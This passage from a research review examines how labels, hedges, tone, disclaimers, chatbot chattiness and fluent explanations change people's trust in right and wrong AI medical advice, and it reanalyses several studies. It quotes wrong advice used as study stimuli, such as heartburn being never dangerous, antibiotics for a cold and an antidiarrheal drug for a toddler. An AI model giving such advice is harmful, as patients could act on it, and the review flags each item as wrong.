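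The labels may also have changed how easily the workers could check the advice. One question was what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects. The correct answer is to keep counselling the family. The wrong answer in the department's version was that, under state guidelines, workers should not insist, a false claim that their training had prepared them to check. The wrong answer in the fellow worker's version was that a colleague had stopped counselling in this situation, which could easily be true even though it is a bad example to follow.

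The difference between 2 of 25 and 18 of 33 is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. There were only five routine questions and five difficult ones, and they weren't perfectly balanced across the chatbots, so a few obvious errors in the department's version could have affected the result. The workers also didn't answer the questions before seeing the advice, so some may already have agreed with it. And they only said what they would do, with no patient in front of them.

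The workers' preferences would have been a poor guide to which version was safest. In paired comparisons, they chose the fellow worker's version 53 of 61 times and the health department's 11 of 61 times. A developer who relied on these preferences would have picked the version whose errors workers accepted 94% of the time. This is a reason for caution about the experiments on DocAI and the AI nurse, which measured only opinions and intentions.

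The health workers' response doesn't show that an official or specialist label protects patients. They had years of training on these very questions, and the label prompted them to use it. Someone who asks an "AI cardiologist" whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin usually has no such training. The label might still make that person stop and think, or it might persuade them that they don't need to. Testing this would require giving laypeople both right and wrong answers from the same AI under a specialist and a general label, then recording what they decide. *But it sounded confident* comes close, since it varied the accuracy, tone and disclaimers of a chatbot's medical advice, but it did not vary the label.

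## Confident, hedged and fluent wording of the same answer

The wording of advice can change how much users trust it. Researchers can test this by keeping an answer the same and varying how certain or conversational it sounds. In most of these experiments, people trusted the confident or conversational version more. Hedges led people to follow fewer wrong answers, but usually fewer right ones too. Hedges helped people tell right answers from wrong ones mainly when they matched the model's real uncertainty or prompted people to check the answer.

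### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, gave 404 American online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer. Everyone could use any source they liked. One group of 114 had no AI, while the others also saw answers from a fictional search engine, "AI system A". The researchers adapted these from real answers by Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, and picked the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. The answers came in three versions:

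- No hedges: every answer began with "Yes" or "No".
- First-person hedges: half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" instead.
- Impersonal hedges: half the answers began with a phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

The rest of each answer, including its links to sources, stayed the same. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

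| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but neither was significant. Participants without AI were the most accurate, but this is weak evidence about AI search in general because the system in this study was wrong half the time. About 93% of these participants' answers drew on an internet search of their own, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged AI answers.

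Kim and colleagues conclude that wording a hedge in the first person matters, but their evidence for this is thin. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. The comparison of hedged with unhedged answers within each group even suggests the opposite. An impersonal hedge significantly lowered agreement, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while a first-person hedge lowered it only from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be chance.

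First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers, which would reconcile these results. "I'm not sure" suggests that the AI is fallible, whereas "it's not clear" suggests that the question is hard. Participants' explanations fit this. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group.

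First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system. Their intention to use it averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 with no hedges and 3.36 with impersonal hedges. One participant found the system too "non-committal" to trust. A company that wants its users to come back therefore has a reason to avoid the wording that most reduced their mistakes.

The strength of a hedge greatly affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists reliance rates for answers that began with more than two dozen phrases. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I would answer it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Some similar phrases had noticeably different rates, such as 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure". Gaps of that size may be noise, because every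 percentage in the list is a multiple of four, which would fit about 25 judgments per phrase.

The 4% is far below the 73% agreement that Kim and colleagues found in their medical experiment for answers beginning with much the same words. The tasks differed, and so did the text after the hedge. In the medical experiment, a paragraph of explanation with links followed the hedge, and participants still had to answer yes or no. A hedge may reduce reliance much less at the top of a long, well-sourced answer than on its own.

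### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Lower trust is useful only if it reduces reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. Kim and colleagues examined this in an exploratory analysis. Each question had two possible answers, so the accuracy figures also show how often people followed right and wrong AI answers.

| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong |
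|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answer | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answer | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 52.0% |

An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15.2 points, but it also lowered acceptance of right answers by 11.7 points. A first-person hedge offered a better trade-off, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of right answers by 3.0. Neither kind significantly raised accuracy on the hedged answers. Across right and wrong answers together, accuracy went from 73.6% to 75.7% with a first-person hedge and from 69.4% to 70.3% with an impersonal one.

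These hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, so any improvement had to come from what people did after reading them. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Thirteen people across the two hedged groups wrote that the AI's uncertainty had prompted them to search. Someone with no time or means to check an answer would probably benefit less from the hedge.

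Whether a hedge helps also depends on how often the model is wrong. The table shows how many correct decisions to expect if a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and people respond to impersonal hedges as they did in this experiment.

| Answers the model hedges | Right answers followed | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 3.3 | 88.6 |
| All 100 | 74.8 | 4.8 | 79.6 |
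| 8 wrong and 8 right | 84.4 | 4.5 | 88.9 |
| Only the 10 wrong | 85.3 | 4.8 | 90.1 |

Hedging every answer leads to nine fewer correct decisions, because people reject about ten more good answers and catch one or two more bad ones. The model in the third row is quite good at detecting its own errors, hedging eight of its ten wrong answers along with eight right ones, yet its hedging barely increases the number of correct decisions. By these figures, an impersonal hedge makes a correct decision more likely only if the answer has at least a 43% chance of being wrong. For a first-person hedge, the threshold is about 26%.

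The calculation treats following wrong advice and ignoring good advice as equally harmful. If following wrong advice is ten times as harmful, as it could be for advice about taking warfarin with ibuprofen, the break-even error rate for the impersonal hedge falls to about 7%. Hedging every answer would then be worthwhile even for a model that is right nine times out of ten. This assumes that people keep responding to hedges. Participants saw them on four of eight answers, and users who saw one on every answer for months might stop noticing them.

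These estimates are rough because they depend on four right and four wrong answers and fewer than a hundred people per group. Kim and colleagues also excluded 38% of the responses they collected, using rules they set in advance, because low-quality responses are common on the platform they used.

### Hedges that match the model's confidence

Hedges could do more than send people to a search engine if they appeared mostly on doubtful answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models and people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The study used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini on short-answer trivia questions. It measured a model's confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, or to the statement that its answer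 was true. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models wrote by default. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 for both multiple-choice models and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. The explanations conveyed very little of this information to readers, who scored between 0.59 and 0.60, not far above the 0.5 of pure guessing.

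Readers of the multiple-choice explanations were also overconfident in the models, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover a wide range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Readers who had found chatbots reliable elsewhere could not have known that this set was unusually hard. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor AUROC, which depends on how readers ranked the answers and not on how high their estimates were overall.

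Participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge. In the multiple-choice experiments they also had to answer the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of the same cases. People who override a model on a subject they don't know may well end up with less accurate answers.

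A second experiment with 179 people varied the wording. The models wrote explanations that said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, whatever their real confidence. For all three models, each step up in stated certainty clearly raised readers' confidence. So people do notice hedges, at least ones this plain.

Telling the model to hedge sometimes changed its reasoning too. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it justified its doubt by writing that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Readers may therefore have lost some confidence because the explanations were worse, though not in the shortest versions, which gave only the hedge and the answer.

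Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They used two cut-offs to assign "not sure" to low confidence, "somewhat sure" to middling confidence and "sure" to high confidence, and kept only the responses in which a participant had happened to see the matching version. In those responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated than with the default explanations, and they separated right from wrong answers better for all three models.

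This is the clearest sign that hedging can improve people's judgment and not just lower their trust. But it comes from a simulation, so nobody used a system whose hedges were consistently informative, and people who did might learn to rely on the hedges more. A real system would also need a good source of confidence estimates. The researchers used internal probabilities, and earlier work on faithful hedging found that a chatbot's ordinary wording reflects these poorly.

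### Longer explanations

The same experiment varied the length of the responses. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations, 34 for short ones, and nine for responses with only a hedge and an answer. Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and trusted responses with no explanation least.

The longer explanations didn't help readers spot errors. Average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare answers, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. Both figures are low partly because the hedges in this experiment were unrelated to accuracy, so paying attention to them didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers seem to find a fluent explanation reassuring whether or not it supports the right answer.

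Expert personas could therefore lead to undeserved trust partly by making answers longer. The detailed role descriptions that Xiao and colleagues tested made answers substantially longer, and readers might find an answer more convincing because of its length, even if it contains no claim of certainty. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test personas, so this remains a guess.

### Confidence scores on wrong predictions

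The drawback of informative confidence is that people will trust it when it is wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) measured this with 272 people who guessed whether Californians earned more or less than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. The adviser was a conventional statistical model, not a language model, and it was right 80% of the time. One group saw only its predictions, while another also saw a confidence score for each one.

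After ten practice rounds, each person made 40 decisions for a bonus payment and learned after each one whether it was correct. The adviser was wrong in eight of the 40. The researchers chose these errors so that four came with suitably low confidence and four with misleadingly high confidence.

People who saw a confidence score that was too high had 2.8 times the odds of following a wrong prediction, compared with people who saw only the prediction. When the score was suitably low, they had 0.6 times the odds. For example, if people would follow 80% of wrong predictions without a score, they would follow about 92% with an overly high score and 71% with a suitably low one.

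The two effects roughly cancelled out, so showing the scores did not significantly change how often people followed wrong predictions overall. The benefit came from the right predictions, which people followed significantly more often when they could see the scores. Accuracy was 82.5% for people who saw the scores, 79.0% for those who saw only the predictions and 78.0% for those with no adviser.

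A fourth group saw how often the adviser had been right about similar individuals, a figure produced by a second model trained on the adviser's mistakes. These participants were also more likely to follow errors that came with a misleadingly high figure. The increase appeared smaller, at 1.9 times the odds, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Feedback didn't protect people from the overconfident errors here, though it had in the experiment by Sah and colleagues. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy in that experiment, so participants could learn to ignore it. Here the scores were useful on the whole, so it made sense to follow them, but doing so misled people on the few occasions when a high score was wrong. A language model that usually hedges well could likewise make its remaining confident mistakes more persuasive. However, a number next to a prediction is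 different from wording in an answer, and nobody has run this comparison with a chatbot's hedges.

### Tone in fifteen medical scenarios

*But it sounded confident*, published in July 2026 by Kerstin Denecke and Elia Gabarron, seems to contradict all this. They showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. An AI tool wrote the replies, with instructions to vary their accuracy, tone (confident or tentative) and use of a disclaimer. Inaccurate advice lowered trust by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, while tone appeared to make little difference.

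The averages below show why this is weak evidence that tone doesn't matter. They are calculated from the published ratings for each scenario, and both ratings are out of seven.

| Advice | Intended tone | Scenarios | Chatbot sounds confident | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Confident | 5 | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Accurate | Tentative | 5 | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Inaccurate | Confident | 3 | 4.01 | 2.62 |
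| Inaccurate | Tentative | 2 | 4.10 | 3.73 |

Participants rated the tentative replies as sounding about as confident as the confident ones, so the study hardly varied perceived confidence, which it was meant to test. Their confidence ratings followed the accuracy of the replies instead. They may have had trouble separating how sure the chatbot sounded from how much they believed it.

Wrong advice scored 1.1 points higher in a tentative tone than in a confident one. But the tentative and confident replies also gave different advice, so hedging may not be why the tentative ones were more persuasive. A confident reply told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous". A tentative one suggested that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water. The second reply would be much easier to believe even if both had the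 same tone.

Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge that, with only three scenarios per complaint, they couldn't combine every tone with every level of accuracy and every kind of disclaimer. All participants saw the scenarios in the same order, so an absurd reply early on could have made them more critical of later ones. Participants reported what they would do about someone else's invented symptoms, and nobody acted on the advice. The researchers judged the advice's accuracy themselves, without a clinician. Their statistical tests of tone compared how confident a reply sounded to participants with how willing those participants were to follow it, which is different from testing whether people trust confident replies more than tentative ones.

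One theme in the written comments was that words such as "probably" and "maybe" reduced people's confidence in the advice, which suggests that tone had an effect. Two small language models sorted these comments and no human checked the results, so this is not strong evidence either.

Of the five inaccurate replies, the one about eye strain was believed most often. 35.7% of participants agreed that it was accurate, 41.7% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Only 11.3% agreed that the heartburn reply was accurate. People seem to reject bad advice fairly well when it breaks a rule they know, such as taking chest pain or a child's fever seriously, and less well when it offers an everyday explanation for an unfamiliar combination of symptoms. Yet 73.9% would have sought a second opinion after reading the eye strain reply, so many of those who believed it wouldn't have relied on it alone.

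Other work suggests that tone can affect decisions, but that the effect varies with the task and the reader. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) compared AI explanations in a neutral tone with explanations in other tones, such as formal, humorous and authoritative (defined as confident, assertive and commanding). When the AI argued for one side of a controversial question, such as whether children should have homework, tone influenced how far people agreed with it. When it acted as an expert and predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, the effect of tone depended on the reader. Across the study, older people were more easily influenced. Participants always saw the neutral tone first, so some of the change could come from practice or fatigue. A debate about homework also has no correct answer, so this result can't show whether tone leads people into error.

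### Disclaimers

A disclaimer such as "This advice is not a substitute for a professional medical opinion" is a caveat rather than a hedge. The heartburn reply ended with that disclaimer, right after telling the user that heartburn is never dangerous.

Denecke and Gabarron found no consistent sign that disclaimers made people more likely to seek a second opinion. Between 50.4% and 88.7% of participants would have sought one in the seven scenarios with a disclaimer, compared with a reported 40.9% to 88.7% in the eight without. The 40.9% figure is inconsistent with the paper's other results for the scenarios without a disclaimer, where at most 20.9% of responses were neutral and at most 15.7% disagreed, which would leave at least 63% in agreement.

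The bigger problem is that only one of the seven scenarios with a disclaimer contained inaccurate advice, compared with four of the eight without. Bad advice is a good reason to want a second opinion, so people had more reason to want one in the scenarios without disclaimers. This difference could easily have hidden a real benefit from disclaimers.

The disclaimers also varied in wording and urgency. The lowest figure, 50.4%, was for an accurate reply about a rash, which most people would reasonably treat without asking anyone else. One of the chest pain replies included an instruction to call emergency services because this could be a heart attack, and a note that the advice didn't replace medical care. The instruction to call for help probably matters more there than the disclaimer. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings specific to the symptom, with instructions on what to do. This seems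 sensible, though their study didn't compare specific warnings with generic ones.

### Conversational style and verification buttons

A conversational style can make people trust an answer even when the answer expresses no certainty. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar reported an experiment in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

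People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. A chatty style seems to keep that assumption from coming to mind. The confidence heuristic is different: people take certainty as a sign of knowledge. Both effects could make a chatbot more credible, and a friendly "AI doctor" that talks about the user's own symptoms might benefit from both without stating anything more firmly.

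But friendly manners don't always make people more gullible. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and varied the etiquette of an AI chatbot. They found that politeness made people less susceptible to its false answers. Politeness and conversational style overlap but aren't the same, and a quiz differs from a single question about one's health.

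Liao and Sundar also tested ways to protect people from the false answers. Some participants had no means of checking. Others saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and the rest had to click such a button before continuing. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Only people who clicked a button trusted the assistant less, and nearly half clicked when it was optional.

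The icon's failure fits the doubts about generic disclaimers. This experiment is better evidence than the 15 medical scenarios because it assigned the warning at random. The results for the optional button are harder to interpret, since people who chose to click it may already have been more suspicious. The required button avoids that problem because everyone in that group had to use it.

A reliable fact check could raise readers' trust in a right answer as well as lower it in a wrong one, whereas a blanket hedge such as "I'm not sure" gives them a reason to doubt either without helping them find out which is true. Liao and Sundar couldn't observe this difference because every answer in their experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. Repeating the experiment with a mixture of true and false health claims would show whether the button makes people better at telling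 true claims from false ones or only more suspicious.

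## Inaccurate medical answers that read like a doctor's

In three studies, laypeople often accepted inaccurate or inappropriate medical answers that sounded professional. People with medical training seemed harder to mislead, although the evidence for that is weaker than it first appears. None of the studies gave a model an expert persona, so they can't show whether a persona makes such errors more convincing.

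### Doctors' replies and GPT-3's

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 300 online participants judge medical answers in three experiments (*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 2025). Their 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, details the methods and results.

The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where registered physicians answer patients, together with the physicians' replies. They then had GPT-3 answer the same questions, using text-davinci-002, a 2022 version that predates ChatGPT, with default settings and apparently no persona. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers, and their grades put 84 in a high-accuracy group and 66 in a low-accuracy group. That proportion doesn't indicate how accurate 2026 models are. Each participant saw ten questions with one answer each, drawn at random from 30 doctors'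 replies, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy ones.

In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. Their accuracy was about what chance would produce: 50% for doctors' replies, 53% for high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones. Their confidence in these guesses was still fairly high, averaging between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5, and was about the same for right and wrong guesses.

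In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. All ratings below except the first are out of five.

| Rating | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy GPT-3 | Low-accuracy GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
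| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy answers significantly higher than the doctors' replies on validity, trust and completeness. They rated the low-accuracy answers slightly higher than the doctors' replies on the same measures, but those differences could be due to chance. The low-accuracy answers also scored slightly below the high-accuracy ones, though not significantly, so participants may have had a weak sense of which answers were poor, but not one that would reliably protect them.

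Willingness to act didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. However, the questions about acting on an answer began with "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question," so participants were predicting what they would do with their own doctor's advice. They might be less willing to follow the same words from a chatbot. The study also doesn't support the claim in the preprint's abstract that people would seek unnecessary medical attention after reading the poor answers, because nobody established which patients needed care.

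### How inaccurate the answers were

Some of the answers that participants accepted may not have been very bad. Four physicians each gave every GPT-3 answer three points for accurate, two for "maybe" (the information was debatable or depended on the situation) and one for inaccurate. A total of nine or less made an answer low-accuracy. Three maybes and one "accurate" add up to nine, so an answer could be classed as low-accuracy without any physician rating it inaccurate.

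The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Three of them later also rated the doctors' replies, giving the doctors an average of 8.1 out of 9 for accuracy and GPT-3 7.0. Six other physicians who didn't know the sources gave the doctors 8.2 and GPT-3 8.1. The first group may have graded GPT-3 harshly because it was an AI. If so, laypeople were sometimes right to accept its "low-accuracy" answers.

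The doctors' replies were also an easy standard to match. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors tend to answer forum questions voluntarily, and probably aim to be useful rather than as thorough as possible. Some of the replies were careless. One, to an American football player who wanted to tape his fingers, misspelled "circulation" and a few shorter words. Participants rated GPT-3's answers significantly easier to understand, at about 4.5 out of five compared with 3.97 for the doctors' answers.

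Clear writing seems a likelier reason for GPT-3's good ratings than length or a confident tone, though Shekar and colleagues didn't test it separately. Length can't explain the ratings, because GPT-3's low-accuracy answers averaged 40 words and the doctors' replies 47. A more confident tone probably doesn't either, because the physicians who didn't know the sources judged GPT-3's answers to be about as definitive as the doctors'. For example, one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to.

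### The "doctor" label on good and bad answers

In the third experiment, 100 people rated answers under one of three randomly assigned labels. The table shows average trust out of five.

| Answer | "Doctor" | "AI" | "Doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' replies | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| High-accuracy GPT-3 | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Low-accuracy GPT-3 | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |

People trusted the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers significantly more when the answers were falsely labeled as a doctor's. The label had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers. It also didn't significantly change people's willingness to follow any kind of answer, which fits earlier evidence that labels affect opinions more easily than decisions.

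Shekar and colleagues suggest that a good answer and a trusted source reinforce each other, which would mean that a doctor's name doesn't improve how people rate bad advice. But they analysed each kind of answer separately and didn't report a test of whether the label's effect differed between good and bad answers. They also ran 24 overall tests, for eight ratings of three kinds of answer. About one would be significant by chance alone, and two were. With only about 33 people per label, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the bad answers.

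### Verity and Max

The HealthTap replies suggest that real doctors don't always write the way readers want them to. Readers' expectations also depend on the doctors they know. In their study, conducted in Bangalore in July 2024, Raghunath and colleagues call the chatbot that followed clinical guidelines Verity and the one that followed local prescribing habits Max, though participants didn't see these names. The table shows what each chatbot recommended.

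| Patient | Verity | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 35 with a cold | Paracetamol if his fever exceeds 100°F, steam inhalation, rest and fluids | Antibiotics for five days, steam inhalation, rest and fluids |
| Child of 18 months with viral diarrhea | Rehydration solution, and zinc for two weeks | Rehydration solution, and an antidiarrheal drug three times a day until symptoms stop |
| Woman of 20 with tension headaches | Oral painkillers for severe pain, good food and sleep | A paracetamol injection that day, good food and sleep |

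Max's advice had real risks. Needless antibiotics contribute to drug resistance, and guidelines advise against antidiarrheal drugs for children under two.

Of the 100 participants, 54 chose Max in at least two of the three cases, a majority small enough to be chance. But 36 of the 50 participants without a university degree preferred Max, compared with 18 of the 50 with one. Medical knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason for this difference, since only two of the 100 participants justified choosing Verity by saying that antibiotics are inappropriate for a viral infection.

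Participants explained why Max seemed like a doctor. One said that Max sounded more like a doctor because it prescribed "a big medicine name". Another thought that Verity offered more options than a typical Indian doctor would, which made it hard to take seriously. Several felt that a consultation should end with a prescription, and that they didn't need a doctor to tell them to rest. An adviser that named a specific drug and gave a short instruction seemed competent to these participants, who took a cautious answer with choices as a sign that the adviser didn't know what to do.

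Some participants also described Max as smarter, more empathetic or more human. The two conversations were nearly the same apart from the treatment, and the researchers swapped the dialogue between the chatbots to rule out any effect of small differences in wording, so people must have inferred these qualities from the treatment. One participant knew that zinc was a treatment for diarrhea but still accepted Max's advice because Max seemed smarter.

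This suggests that an expert style may not work everywhere. A developer might tell a model to write like an experienced doctor and get answers that weigh several options, as a doctor in another country might. Some patients in Bangalore would find those answers less professional and might go to someone who prescribes antibiotics. However, the study used a convenience sample from one institutional campus and had no comparison group in another country.

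The researchers then showed 100 new participants Max alongside a third chatbot, Clarity, which gave Verity's advice with a short explanation. This time, 85% preferred the chatbot that followed the guidelines. People without a degree still chose Max more often than people with one did, but Clarity gained support in both groups.

In the case of the cold, Clarity's explanation also directly criticized Max's advice on the same page, saying that Clarity's treatment was preferable to antibiotics. The page included no reply from Max with a reason for its advice, such as that antibiotics would prevent complications. One participant said that an explanation made it possible to work out whether a treatment was wrong. That may be true of some explanations, but a chatbot can also write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

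### Convincing reasons for wrong diagnoses

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of both right and wrong diagnoses. They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues who studied personas and confidence. *Nature Medicine* published the dermatology study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

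In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed an ordinary mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged each image with and without help from an image-recognition AI. The researchers chose the images so that this AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Depending on the group, its diagnosis came with only a confidence score, a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

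The other AI made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V only explained it. The prompt presented the diagnosis as settled, even when it was wrong, and asked GPT-4V for the reasons in short bullet points, listing only criteria it was certain of. The prompt therefore gave GPT-4V no opportunity to disagree and strongly encouraged it to sound sure, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

With AI help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The next table shows the change in percentage points for each group.

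| What came with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the largest effect, both when the diagnosis was right and when it was wrong. Compared with the confidence score alone, they significantly widened the gap between how much people gained from right diagnoses and how much they lost from wrong ones. But people already lost 14.6 points from a wrong diagnosis shown by itself, over two thirds of what they lost when it came with an explanation. Most of the loss therefore came from following the AI at all. The fluent text added 6.5 points to the loss, which isn't significant on its own, partly because each person saw only two wrong diagnoses.

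People who deferred more to the AI were still more accurate, because the AI was right five times out of six. If people kept responding the same way, the written explanation would lead to more accurate answers on average than the bare diagnosis as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. That threshold treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, which few patients would accept. AI help raised accuracy by 11.1 points for ordinary moles but by an insignificant 0.5 points for melanomas, so it mostly stopped people from mistaking moles for cancer.

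A quick check would not have exposed many of the misleading explanations. GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, the AI had misdiagnosed an atypical but noncancerous mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by pointing out that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Someone who looked again might well have seen the asymmetry and felt more certain of the wrong answer. To reject it, they would have needed to know that a mole can be irregular without being melanoma.

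Poor explanations still persuaded people. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its supporting material was poor, GPT-4V's text improved people's accuracy by roughly 10 points more than heat maps or similar images did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when they had an explanation from GPT-4V.

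### Expertise as protection

In the second experiment, which set a much harder task, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images. Ten of the images showed one of the four skin conditions the study focused on. The AI was right about four times in five. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 points with its help. The diagnosis alone helped them most (25.8 points) and GPT-4V's explanations helped least (17.7 points), but this difference wasn't significant. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed.

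Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors. They argue that an expert compares the AI's reasons with existing knowledge, whereas a layperson may have nothing else to go on. This explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures are poor evidence that the physicians resisted. At 11.5%, accuracy has little room to fall, and a physician who would have been wrong anyway could adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis without changing the score. The study would need to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answers, whether or not their own initial diagnoses were correct.

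The physicians also made limited use of the AI's correct answers. With AI help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, far below the AI's own accuracy, although the right diagnosis was among their three answers in about 60%. They may have been more cautious about the AI in general but not much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The laypeople and physicians did different tasks, so Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They report that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Their statistical test compares the share of "deferential" participants, who got cases right only when the AI was right. That share was about seven percentage points higher among the students.

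This measure can count lack of skill as deference. A physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of cases right would have a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing two cases that the AI also got wrong, so the study would probably count this physician as deferential. Students presumably know less dermatology than physicians, so more of them would miss those cases even if they ignored the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). People who need help may well be easier to mislead, but this measure would produce some of that pattern even if they weren't.

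Physicians also appeared to defer more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. With GPT-4V's explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher in this order. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance. However, each of the study's eight groups had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to roughly four people. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy for physicians or laypeople. Xu and colleagues recommend asking people to commit to an answer first, which is a sensible precaution, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

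Better evidence that knowledge can protect people comes from the health workers in Rajasthan, who rejected nearly all the wrong advice from the health department's chatbot but accepted nearly all the wrong advice from a fellow worker's. Their training may have protected them only when something prompted them to use it. A physician who reads a fluent explanation at the end of a long shift might, like the workers who heard from a colleague, have nothing to prompt them to use their training.

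### Expert style, clarity and reasons

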